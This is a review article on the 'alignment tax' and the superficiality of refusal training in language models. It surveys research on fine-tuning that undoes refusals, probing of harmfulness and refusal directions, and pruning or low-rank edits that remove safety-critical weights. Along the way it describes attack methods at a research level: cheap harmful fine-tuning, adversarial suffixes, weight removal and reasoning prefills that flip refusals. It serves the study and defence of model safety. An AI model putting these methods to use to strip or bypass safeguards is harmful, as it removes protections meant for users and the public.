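# Safety-critical components in language models and the alignment tax

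## Safety training, its cost and its fragility

Safety alignment trains a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Chat models such as ChatGPT go through this training before release. It can make a model worse at ordinary tasks, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Its effects are also easy to undo. Customers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own, and afterwards the model may answer requests it used to refuse.

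In March 2026 North Carolina State University announced a study of the cost and fragility of safety training by Jianwei Li, a doctoral student, and Jung-Eun Kim, an assistant professor of computer science. In the announcement, *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, Kim describes the alignment tax as a loss of accuracy in a model's answers that comes with safety alignment. Li says existing models "generally incorporate safety alignment at a superficial level", which lets users get around it. He says a model will probably refuse to explain how to steal money, but is more likely to explain it to someone who wants to steal money to help people. Fine-tuning can make the problem worse.

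In the ICLR paper *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2026) argue that safety alignment teaches a capable model little more than whether to answer or refuse a request. They report that about 1.3% of the units in one chat model are critical to that choice. They propose freezing such units (holding their weights fixed) during fine-tuning, and limiting alignment training to units that otherwise do little. According to Kim, they showed that they could minimize the alignment tax and preserve a model's safety through fine-tuning. The paper tests the two methods separately and on different models, so no single experiment shows both results.

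### The model and its training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability goes to "Paris". A program picks one token, often the most probable, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Since every token already in the answer is part of the input for the next, the opening words strongly influence the rest. An answer that starts with "Sorry, I can't" will most likely continue as a refusal, and one that starts with "Here's how" will most likely continue as help.

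Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, and a stack of transformer blocks updates these lists one block after another. A block has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens into the list for the current one, and the feed-forward part then processes each token's list by itself. Li and Kim write both parts in one simplified form:

f(X) = Bσ(AX)

Here X is the input, A and B are matrices (tables of numbers called weights), and σ is a simple non-linear function. In the feed-forward part, each row of A multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights and adds up the results, and σ turns the sum into the activation of one neuron. The matching column of B sets how strongly that activation affects each number in the output. Li and Kim's claims concern units, where a unit is one neuron, or the corresponding channel in the attention part, together with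 the weights that lead into and out of it. Removing a unit means deleting a row of A and the matching column of B. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the Meta model they used for most of their results, has about seven billion weights.

In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. After each prediction, an algorithm shifts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. For example, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more writing assignments of the same kind, but after further training the model wrote the story.

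That further training had three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them (instruction tuning). The contractors then ranked alternative answers, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model was trained on new prompts to raise the scores its answers received from the reward model. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. All this took much less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues put the imitation step at 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning at 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

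These steps did not teach the model to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues let their model comply with harmful requests and left refusals to later work. Safety alignment adds refusals by training the model on examples of declined requests or by rewarding it for declining. Commercial developers tend to blend this with the earlier steps, but Li and Kim kept the stages separate in some small models of their own. They first trained the base model Llama-2-7B on about a thousand instruction examples, after removing 13 that concerned safety, and then on a dataset of harmful requests with suitable responses. An automatic judge found unsafe answers to 95.3% of a set of harmful requests after the instruction stage and to 1.09% after the safety stage. The model's helpfulness score rose slightly after the safety stage, from 2.85 to 3.06, so adding refusals did not make it less helpful, at least on that measure.

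### The alignment tax

The alignment tax on a given test is the score before alignment training minus the score after it:

tax = score before − score after

Ouyang and colleagues supply real numbers. SQuADv2 is a test in which the model answers questions about a passage, or recognises that the passage holds no answer. The largest GPT-3 model scored 64.30 on it before RLHF and 43.68 afterwards, a tax of 20.62 points. They then tried a variant in which the model kept practising next-token prediction on pretraining text during the reinforcement learning. That brought the score back to 59.85 and the tax down to 4.45. Other tests behaved quite differently:

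| Test | Before | After RLHF | Tax | After RLHF with pretraining text | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions on a passage) | 64.30 | 43.68 | 20.62 | 59.85 | 4.45 |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers in a passage) | 27.53 | 13.08 | 14.45 | 15.23 | 12.30 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation, %) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 3.8 | 80.7 | −2.6 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows, %) | 56.3 | 70.4 | −14.1 | 66.8 | −10.5 |

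A model's alignment tax varies with the test and the prompt, and a negative tax is a gain. The figures above come from prompts without worked examples. With a few worked examples, the variant with pretraining text scored 69.93 on SQuADv2 against 69.75 for the original GPT-3, so there was no tax on that test. These figures measure the effect of learning to follow instructions. The model did not learn to refuse, so they don't show how refusal training would affect its scores.

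The term *alignment tax* is older than these measurements. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is merely as competent as possible, which is broader than a drop in test scores. The *alignment tax* page on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this discussion takes place, also includes developers' time and extra computing. It describes two extremes: with no tax, there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and with a total tax, an aligned system is useless.

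Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made early measurements of the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), using a very mild form of alignment. They gave models a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, and compared test scores with and without it. On two tests of writing Python code, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion weights, did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but changes in formatting affected them much more. The researchers called their section on these results "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and cautioned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance. Three months later, Ouyang and colleagues found such a reduction. They noted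 that developers may not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, and that such a tax gives users a reason to prefer models that are unaligned but more capable.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Companies often fine-tune chat models to fit a subject or a house style. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects refusals. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. OpenAI's GPT-4 graded each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

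Deliberate attacks turned out to be trivial. Ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%. The more surprising result concerned customers with no bad intentions. Qi and colleagues trained the models for a single pass on popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, such as Alpaca, which has 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and Dolly, from the company Databricks. The harmfulness rate rose every time:

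| Harmless dataset | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% → 18.8% | not applicable |

The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

The arithmetic of fine-tuning makes this less mysterious. Write θ for the weights of the finished model and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes. For training examples with instructions s, a user's message u and a target answer a, the algorithm looks for the Δθ that minimises

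−Σ log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

which means that it makes the target answers as probable as it can. When no example contains a harmful request, no term in the sum penalises a change that happens to undo refusals. That explains why nothing prevents the damage, but not why it occurs. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its earlier training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might pull against each other, and did not test either idea. They did find that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm. Mixing 250 to 1,000 examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%.

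Those models date from 2023, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight more recent chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Most of the runs used LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs that used it on the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly did not weaken refusals.

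That last result may not be reliable. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on the mathematics set GSM8K, but Cao and colleagues found that the same model kept refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on the same set. Chance also affects the results. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run and changed only the random seed, compliance could differ by as much as 26 points.

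They also have evidence on whether fine-tuning makes a model forget which requests are harmful. Before fine-tuning, they fitted a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal numbers at the end of the request. Without any changes, the classifier still worked almost perfectly on all 138 fine-tuned versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The models refused less even though they still contained the information that a request was harmful, at least in a form that a classifier can read.

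### How researchers measure safety and ability

The usual measure of safety in this field is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse. A lower rate indicates a safer model. The rate depends on the choice of test requests and on who or what decides whether a response is a refusal.

Li and Kim use 520 requests from AdvBench and the 330 HEx-PHI requests from Qi and colleagues. They used 420 of the AdvBench requests to find the safety-critical units and set aside 100 to test what happens when they remove units. In the fine-tuning experiments, however, they appear to have used all 520. They report an initial attack success rate of 0.19% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is one request in 520 and is impossible with only 100. If they did use all 520, most of the AdvBench requests they tested their remedy on were ones they had also used to choose the units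 it protects. They did not use HEx-PHI to choose the units, so it is the cleaner test.

The simplest way to judge an attack is to search the response for standard refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if none appear. This is fast and easy to repeat but crude, since a response can apologise and then help anyway, or contain none of the phrases and still give no useful help with the harmful request. The alternative is to have another model judge the response. Li and Kim use GPT-4 to rate responses on the scale from 1 to 5. They also compute an attack success rate using Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe.

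The choice of judge can affect results as much as the effect under study. Before any fine-tuning, the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 has an attack success rate on AdvBench of 15.19% when judged by keywords and 40.38% when judged by Llama Guard, which Li and Kim consider more accurate. Comparisons before and after a treatment are only meaningful if both measurements use the same judge. GPT-4's harmfulness rate uses a still stricter standard for harm, since it excludes responses that score 4.

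A model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, so researchers test ability alongside safety. Three tests recur in Li and Kim's work:

- GSM8K consists of school-level mathematics word problems. Llama-2-7B-Chat gets 22.97% of them right. Li and Kim also use the set as harmless data for fine-tuning.
- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on a wide range of academic and professional subjects, with four options each, so that guessing gives about 25%. Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 46.35%.
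- MT-Bench measures helpfulness in conversation. The model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades both answers on a scale from 1 to 10.

None of the three measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

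## The claim that safety training teaches a choice between answering and refusing

Li and Kim adapted their hypothesis from the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, a claim about alignment in general that Zhou and colleagues at Meta proposed in 2023 in *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*. The older hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, web text contains many styles of writing, including that of a helpful assistant, and alignment teaches the model to use that one.

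If this is right, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues trained a LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges rated its answers as equal or preferable to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on using language models to review scientific literature. A later paper, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models with their aligned versions token by token. It reports that the two behave almost identically at most positions and differ mostly in stylistic tokens.

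Li and Kim narrow the hypothesis to safety. They propose that safety alignment teaches an unsafe model that can fulfil harmful requests "the correct reasoning direction" and a simple way of refusing. They use "reasoning direction" to mean the internal choice between fulfilling a request and declining it. The model refuses with one of a few stock replies, such as a statement that the request violates safety guidelines.

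The paper distinguishes its hypothesis from the older one in three ways. It assumes that the model already has the knowledge and reasoning ability it needs. This makes the hypothesis easier to test than the older one, because when an aligned model disappoints a user in general conversation, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in pretraining or in alignment. Refusals also come in standard forms, whereas general alignment has to satisfy many different preferences. Safety training is then left with a binary classification between fulfilling the request and refusing it.

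The argument for this claim is that a model able to explain how to make a bomb already knows the chemistry, so safety training only has to change whether it gives the explanation. This is plausible, but it assumes that pretraining also leaves the model able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model might know how to pick a lock and still miss the signs that a user wants to break into someone else's flat. If safety training has to teach the model to recognise harmful requests, it teaches more than a choice between answering and refusing.

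### The probing experiment

No one can sample enough of a model's possible answers to describe its behaviour fully, so Li and Kim looked for signs of the choice inside the model. They compared hidden states, the lists of numbers that each transformer block outputs for each token.

They needed models that differed only in safety training, so they made pairs from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 using the two separate training stages described earlier. One model in each pair had only the instruction stage, which used the LIMA examples that weren't about safety. The other also had the safety stage, which used a dataset called ALERT.

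Each harmful request then went into the models in three forms:

- the request alone, for example "How to make a bomb?"
- the request followed by the opening of a refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't..."
- the request followed by the opening of a helpful answer, such as "Here's how..."

For two hidden states u and v, the cosine distance is

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Write h(q) for the hidden state of the request alone, h(q + r) for the version with the refusal opening and h(q + a) for the version with the helpful opening. The prediction for a safety-trained model was

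d(h(q), h(q + r)) < d(h(q), h(q + a))

and the reverse for its untrained partner. In other words, the bare request should already resemble a refusal in one model and an answer in the other.

The results matched the prediction. Li and Kim also report that the safety-trained models showed a clear preference in every transformer block, while the differences in the other models were smaller. They conclude that safety training reshapes the decision at several levels of the model. Their evidence by layer is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because their plot covers only Llama 3.1 and gives absolute differences between the two distances. It shows how strongly each block separates the two openings, but not which opening is nearer.

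Li and Kim call the evidence necessary but not sufficient, meaning the pattern should appear if the hypothesis is true but could also appear if it is false. A language model's hidden states carry information about what is likely to come next. After training on hundreds of refusals, the likely continuation of a bomb request is "Sorry", so adding "Sorry, I can't" gives the model words it already predicted. The short distance may then reflect familiarity with a stock phrase. A useful control would add the same refusal opening to a harmless question about baking bread. Another would decline the harmful request in words that never occur in the safety data. If the distances depended on the stock phrase in both cases, they would be weak evidence of a decision.

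The second problem seems more serious to the extent that the hypothesis is about superficiality. The experiment supports the claim that safety training makes refusal the favoured course inside the model, but almost any account of safety training predicts that. A model that had learned a great deal about harm from safety training would also lean towards refusing the bomb request, and would show the same distances. The distances therefore can't test the distinctive part of the hypothesis, which is that training teaches little else.

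### From a binary choice to a few units

Li and Kim then argue that a small subset of units should be enough for the task because it amounts to a binary classification plus a selection among stock refusals. But a small number of possible outputs does not imply that a task needs few units. Deciding whether a large number is prime has two possible answers, and the computation can be long.

The inference does work if the hard part is already done. Suppose that a model's hidden state h(x) for a request x already separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Training could then fit a simple rule,

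p(refuse | x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

where w is one list of weights, b is a single number and σ here is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The hidden states of Llama-2-7B have 4,096 numbers, so the rule needs 4,097, a minute part of a model with seven billion weights. If h(x) does not separate the requests, training has to change how the model computes h(x), and the binary output sets no limit on how much of the model that involves.

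Even in the favourable case, the rule shows only that a small change could produce refusals. Ordinary training adjusts every weight that isn't frozen, and may spread the change across many of them. Li and Kim likewise write that safety relies on a few units but is not constructed by them. Their figure of about 1.3% rests only on a separate experiment in which they removed units.

### How much of alignment is superficial

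Chen, Perin and colleagues came close to testing the favourable case directly. The last step of a language model is an output layer, a matrix W that turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), they kept all the transformer blocks of a base model fixed and trained only an addition to this matrix, ΔW. The modified model produces the scores

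(W + ΔW) f(x)

where f(x) is the base model's own final hidden state. They chose the ΔW that brought the resulting token probabilities as close as possible to those of the finished chat model. Whatever this recovers they call superficial knowledge, since nothing upstream of the choice of token has changed. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Harm score on AdvBench (lower is safer) |
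|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| Finished chat model | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |
| Base model with new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Base model trained on LIMA data | 5.8% | 42% | 4.63 |
| Base model with a prompt of examples (Urial) | 4.9% | 41% | 1.29 |

The new output layer recovered all of the measured gain in safety, including with the 13-billion-weight model. Averaged over the two sizes, it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. In one problem, the modified model set out the right steps in the right order but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894, while the chat model got the correct total of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial for safety, but that reasoning depends on something deeper.

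This is the best support here for the distinction Li and Kim draw between safety and alignment in general. It also bears on their missing assumption. The base model's hidden states must already contain enough information to distinguish AdvBench requests from maths problems, because the new layer had no other input. But AdvBench requests are blatantly harmful, and spotting them may take little more than noticing a dangerous subject. In the LIMA row, instruction training alone made the model less safe, so whatever the base model can recognise does not lead to refusals by itself.

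The result is harder to reconcile with Li and Kim's account of where safety is located in a model. They count units in the attention and feed-forward blocks, and the output layer lies outside those blocks, so a model can evidently learn to refuse through a change that touches none of their units. Finding one small change that is enough to produce refusals therefore doesn't show which parts a commercially trained chat model uses.

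Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, attacked the older hypothesis on the amount of data. They fine-tuned models with fewer than ten billion weights on growing numbers of examples and found that performance followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is performance, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data multiplies performance by the same factor, 2^(1/b), so there is no point at which a thousand examples have done the job. They also warn that a single preference vote, in which a judge picks the better of two answers, can mislead on reasoning tasks. LIMA's 43% was a result of roughly that kind. Their conclusion was that the hypothesis may oversimplify how models learn. It does not touch the narrower claim about safety, which sets aside any abilities the model still lacks.

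Part of this dispute comes from the word "superficial". It can mean that alignment needs few examples, that it changes few weights, or that a good prompt can replace it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all of these on one scale, the length of a computer program. For a task T and a target score δ, they define

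C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, when the program can also use a model with weights θ

Training examples, added weights and prompts all count towards the length of the program, but the pretrained model does not. According to the hypothesis, many tasks have a large C(T, δ) but a small C(T, δ | θ). Neither quantity is computable, but the length of any working program that researchers find is an upper limit on C(T, δ | θ).

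Some of those programs are very short. The pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. The score of the smallest model, SmolLM3, levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes. On this measure, Vergara-Browne and colleagues can accept Raghavendra's finding and keep the hypothesis, since a short program may be enough for a good score while the best score requires a very long one. They give no threshold for what counts as short.

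They also see no reason for Chen's test to count knowledge as superficial only if an output layer can learn it. Training only the output layer of OLMo3-7B gave neither a short program nor a high maths score. The objection matters more for mathematics, where Chen's method may overstate how deep the remaining knowledge is, than for safety, where the output layer recovered everything the test could measure.

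Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure a safety task, but their definition suggests that such a task would need careful design. One line of code that prints "Sorry, I can't help with that" gets a perfect safety score on AdvBench without any language model. Refusal becomes a complex task only when the test also includes harmless requests that the program must answer, especially ones that sound harmful. Chen's modified model answered maths problems, so it was not refusing everything, but AdvBench has no harmless requests that sound harmful.

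### Judging harm and refusing

The missing assumption was that a model can already recognise harm before it learns to refuse. This requires recognising and refusing to be separable, and several groups have since looked for each of them inside models. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed formatting tokens that chat software adds after it. They had noticed that models refuse much less when those formatting tokens are missing.

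When the model wrongly answered a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the request still resembled those of other harmful requests, but by the end of the formatting that follows, it resembled those of requests the model accepts. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. These mistakes suggest that the hidden state at the end of the request reflects whether the request is harmful, and the one at the end of the formatting reflects whether the model will answer or refuse.

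In a longer post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers suggest that the later position might also track harm, with the model getting some cases wrong. To distinguish between the two readings, they computed a harmfulness direction, which is the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, and a refusal direction from the later position. ("Direction" here is geometric, unlike Li and Kim's "reasoning direction".) Adding a multiple of either direction to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests.

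Zhao and colleagues then changed the question, asking the models after each harmless request whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A push towards refusing and a push towards seeing harm now lead to different words. The models switched to "Certainly" when the harmfulness direction was added, but generally kept to "No" when the refusal direction was added. Zhao and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the two directions do different things.

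The result has not fully held up. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated this kind of test on newer models. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Llama, however, it reversed none in a stricter test that matched the size of the added vector and compared it with vectors in random directions.

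Studies also disagree about where in the model harmfulness and refusal diverge. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found the harmfulness and refusal directions of Llama-3.1-8B closest together around layer 12 and furthest apart in layers 20 to 28, and found a similar structure in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, reports that the two directions are nearly at right angles in every layer. In that model, the harm signal is strongest at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal keeps growing into the late layers. The studies may disagree because they define refusal differently, one by a difference between prompts and the other by the change in hidden state when the model refuses. Either way, a single distance between a request and a refusal opening, as in the probing experiment, mixes harmfulness and refusal, which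 can vary independently.

Separation in a finished chat model doesn't show which part came first. Zhao and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both studied models that had already had safety training. Cao and colleagues' classifier could still pick out harmful requests after fine-tuning had weakened refusals. Finding the order requires a model with published intermediate versions. Reblitz-Richardson used one, OLMo-3-7B from the research institute Ai2, and tracked its representation of moral content, meaning the directions that separate stories with a moral element from neutral ones.

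That representation formed early in pretraining. Its cosine similarity to the version at the end of pretraining was 0.869 after 1,000 steps and rose to 0.999. Instruction training lowered the similarity to 0.757, and it stayed there through later stages. Post-training, however, built most of the refusal direction. The closest equivalent in the base model had a similarity of only 0.155 to the one in the finished model, about twice what a matched random comparison would give.

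Li and Kim's claim requires this ordering, with knowledge first and refusal added later. But the ordering supports their claim less than it appears to, because moral content is not the same as harmfulness. In the models where Reblitz-Richardson measured the overlap, most of the harmfulness direction lay outside the moral representation. A causal test on OLMo pointed to a similar separation. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests on which the model's moral judgement differed, and copied parts of the hidden state from one to the other. Copying 16 moral directions carried over 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction had about as large an effect on refusal. The model seems to refuse based on a narrow cue of harm, without using most of its moral knowledge. However, the test used only 42 pairs, and the confidence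 interval for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo also seldom refuses, declining only about 17% of the most severe requests in one of the tests.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, a comparable test carried over 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement, so refusal there appears to draw on moral content broadly. Removing the refusal direction also cut the model's accuracy on moral judgement from 75% to 60%, while in OLMo it made almost no difference. Li and Kim's probing experiment included Llama 3.1, so this case is more relevant to their work than OLMo, and it fits the idea of a small, detachable choice less well. Some accounts hold that safety training changes a model's output but does not fully change its underlying representations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, describes these accounts as hypotheses tied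 to particular models and interventions, "rather than settled explanations".

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before answering. Reblitz-Richardson began that reasoning with a passage arguing that a harmless request was dangerous, and the model refused in all seven cases. When the passage argued that a harmful request was acceptable, the model complied in six of ten cases. The samples are small, but in a model that reasons this way, the choice between answering and refusing can still change after the model has read the request.

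## How safety-critical units are found

Li and Kim based much of the design of their removal experiment, which produced the 1.3% figure, on an earlier study at Princeton University. Wei, Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a chat model that contributes only to its safety in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They argued that if this part is small, it may help explain why a little fine-tuning undoes refusals.

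Safety-critical units are hard to isolate because refusing also takes ordinary abilities. To decline a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model has to understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal, and write a sentence declining. A model that can no longer write a sentence can't refuse either, so a search for the parts that matter most to refusals will also turn up many that the model needs for everything else.

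### Safety in single weights

Wei and colleagues worked with single weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat and its 13-billion-weight sibling. (Confusingly, they call these weights "neurons".) They scored each weight twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with answers. For an example x, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(response | prompt)

which is small when the model finds the response likely. The score of a weight W_ij on that example is

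I(W_ij, x) = |W_ij · ∂L(x)/∂W_ij|

The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, and the size of the weight is how far it is from zero. Their product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.02 scores 0.01. The final score is the average of these scores over a dataset.

Removing the weights with the highest safety scores eliminated refusals, but it also cut the smaller model's average accuracy on six tests from 58% to about 35%. The tests offer two or four options per question, so guessing would give about 37.5%. The model could no longer do the tests, which makes its failure to refuse weak evidence about safety.

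The remedy was to subtract one set from the other. Take the top q% of weights by safety score, and drop any that are also in the top p% by utility score:

S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p)

Wei and colleagues tried many values of p and q. Four of their better settings for the smaller model show what they had to trade:

| p | q | Weights removed | Attack success rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
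| 7 | 3 | 0.86% | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.94% | 21% | 55% |
| 6 | 5 | 2.10% | 70% | 53% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.41% | 92% | 51% |

The intact model had an attack success rate of about zero. The paper reports that safety-critical regions make up about 3% of the weights and that removing them affects utility only mildly. "Mildly" understates the loss in the last row, where the intact model scored about 20 points above guessing and the damaged one about 13. The damaged model therefore lost roughly a third of the measured ability as well as the refusals.

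Smaller removals can apparently make refusals much easier to overcome without eliminating them. The researchers also tested the models with adversarial suffixes, strings of characters that an algorithm has optimised to make a model comply. These suffixes never worked on the intact 13-billion-weight model. With less than 1% of its weights removed, that model still refused at least 70% of direct requests, but the suffixes succeeded 82% to 92% of the time.

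They also tried the more obvious approach of looking for parts of the model whose outputs distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up each block's attention). About half of the classifiers were more than 95% accurate, and even the worst reached 78%. For the same loss in the model's accuracy, removing the heads with the best classifiers damaged safety less than removing the weights found by subtraction. Information about harm is spread throughout the model, so finding it in a component doesn't show that refusals depend on that component.

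### Safety in ranks

A weight matrix can also be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in the input and writes one pattern to the output. The number of pieces a matrix needs is its rank, which for the matrices in Llama-2-7B-Chat is 4,096. Wei and colleagues call the pieces themselves ranks. They found the pieces that account for most of a matrix's output on each dataset, and then computed the part to remove as

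ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W

Here Π_s keeps only the output directions that matter most on the refusal data. I is the identity matrix, and (I − Π_u) removes whatever lies along directions that ordinary answers use. This is the same subtraction as before, applied to directions.

Removing safety ranks worked better with the subtraction. The paper gives the share of safety-critical ranks as about 2.5%, or fewer than 100 of 4,096, but one of the best settings changed only six per matrix. That setting raised the attack success rate to 71% and kept accuracy at 59%, about the same as in the intact model. Without the subtraction, removing only the top safety rank lowered accuracy to 38%. Changing even six ranks usually alters every weight in the matrix a little, because each rank spans the whole matrix.

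### Freezing the weights did not help

If refusals depend on a few weights, freezing those weights during fine-tuning ought to protect them. Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca while freezing a growing share of the weights, starting with those that had the highest safety scores. These are the attack success rates afterwards:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
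|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing almost half of the model made no difference when it was fine-tuned on 50 or 100 examples. Freezing helped only against the lightest fine-tuning, and even then the researchers call it effective only with more than half of the weights frozen. Their explanation, taken from work on toxic language in a smaller model, is that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism. The frozen weights would still do what they did before, but the model's answer would no longer depend on them. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

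The training in this experiment seems to have been unusually destructive. Qi and colleagues reported a harmfulness rate of 16.1% after training the same model on the whole of Alpaca, while a hundred examples were enough to produce a rate of 94% here. GPT-4 judged one and a search for refusal phrases the other, but that difference can hardly explain the whole gap. The table is good evidence that freezing fails against harsh fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about gentler fine-tuning. This limitation matters because Li and Kim themselves propose freezing as a remedy.

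### From weights to units

Li and Kim searched for whole units instead of single weights. Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks, each with 11,008 feed-forward neurons and 4,096 attention channels, or about 483,000 units if each counts once. On that count, their 1.3% is about 6,300 units, each with thousands of weights leading into and out of it. The earlier 3% is a share of weights, so the lower percentage doesn't show that Li and Kim found a more compact mechanism.

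Following the earlier design, the safety data pair the 420 AdvBench requests with the chat model's refusals, and the utility data are instructions and answers from Alpaca, excluding items that concern safety. Wei and colleagues collected several responses to each of the 420 requests, which yielded 7,220 pairs, and a sample of 128 pairs was enough to compute the scores. They also made a short version of the refusals that kept only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry", and it located safety-critical weights about as well as the full text did. This fits the idea that the decision shows in the first few words, but it also means that a search based on refusals may partly find whatever produces a stock apology.

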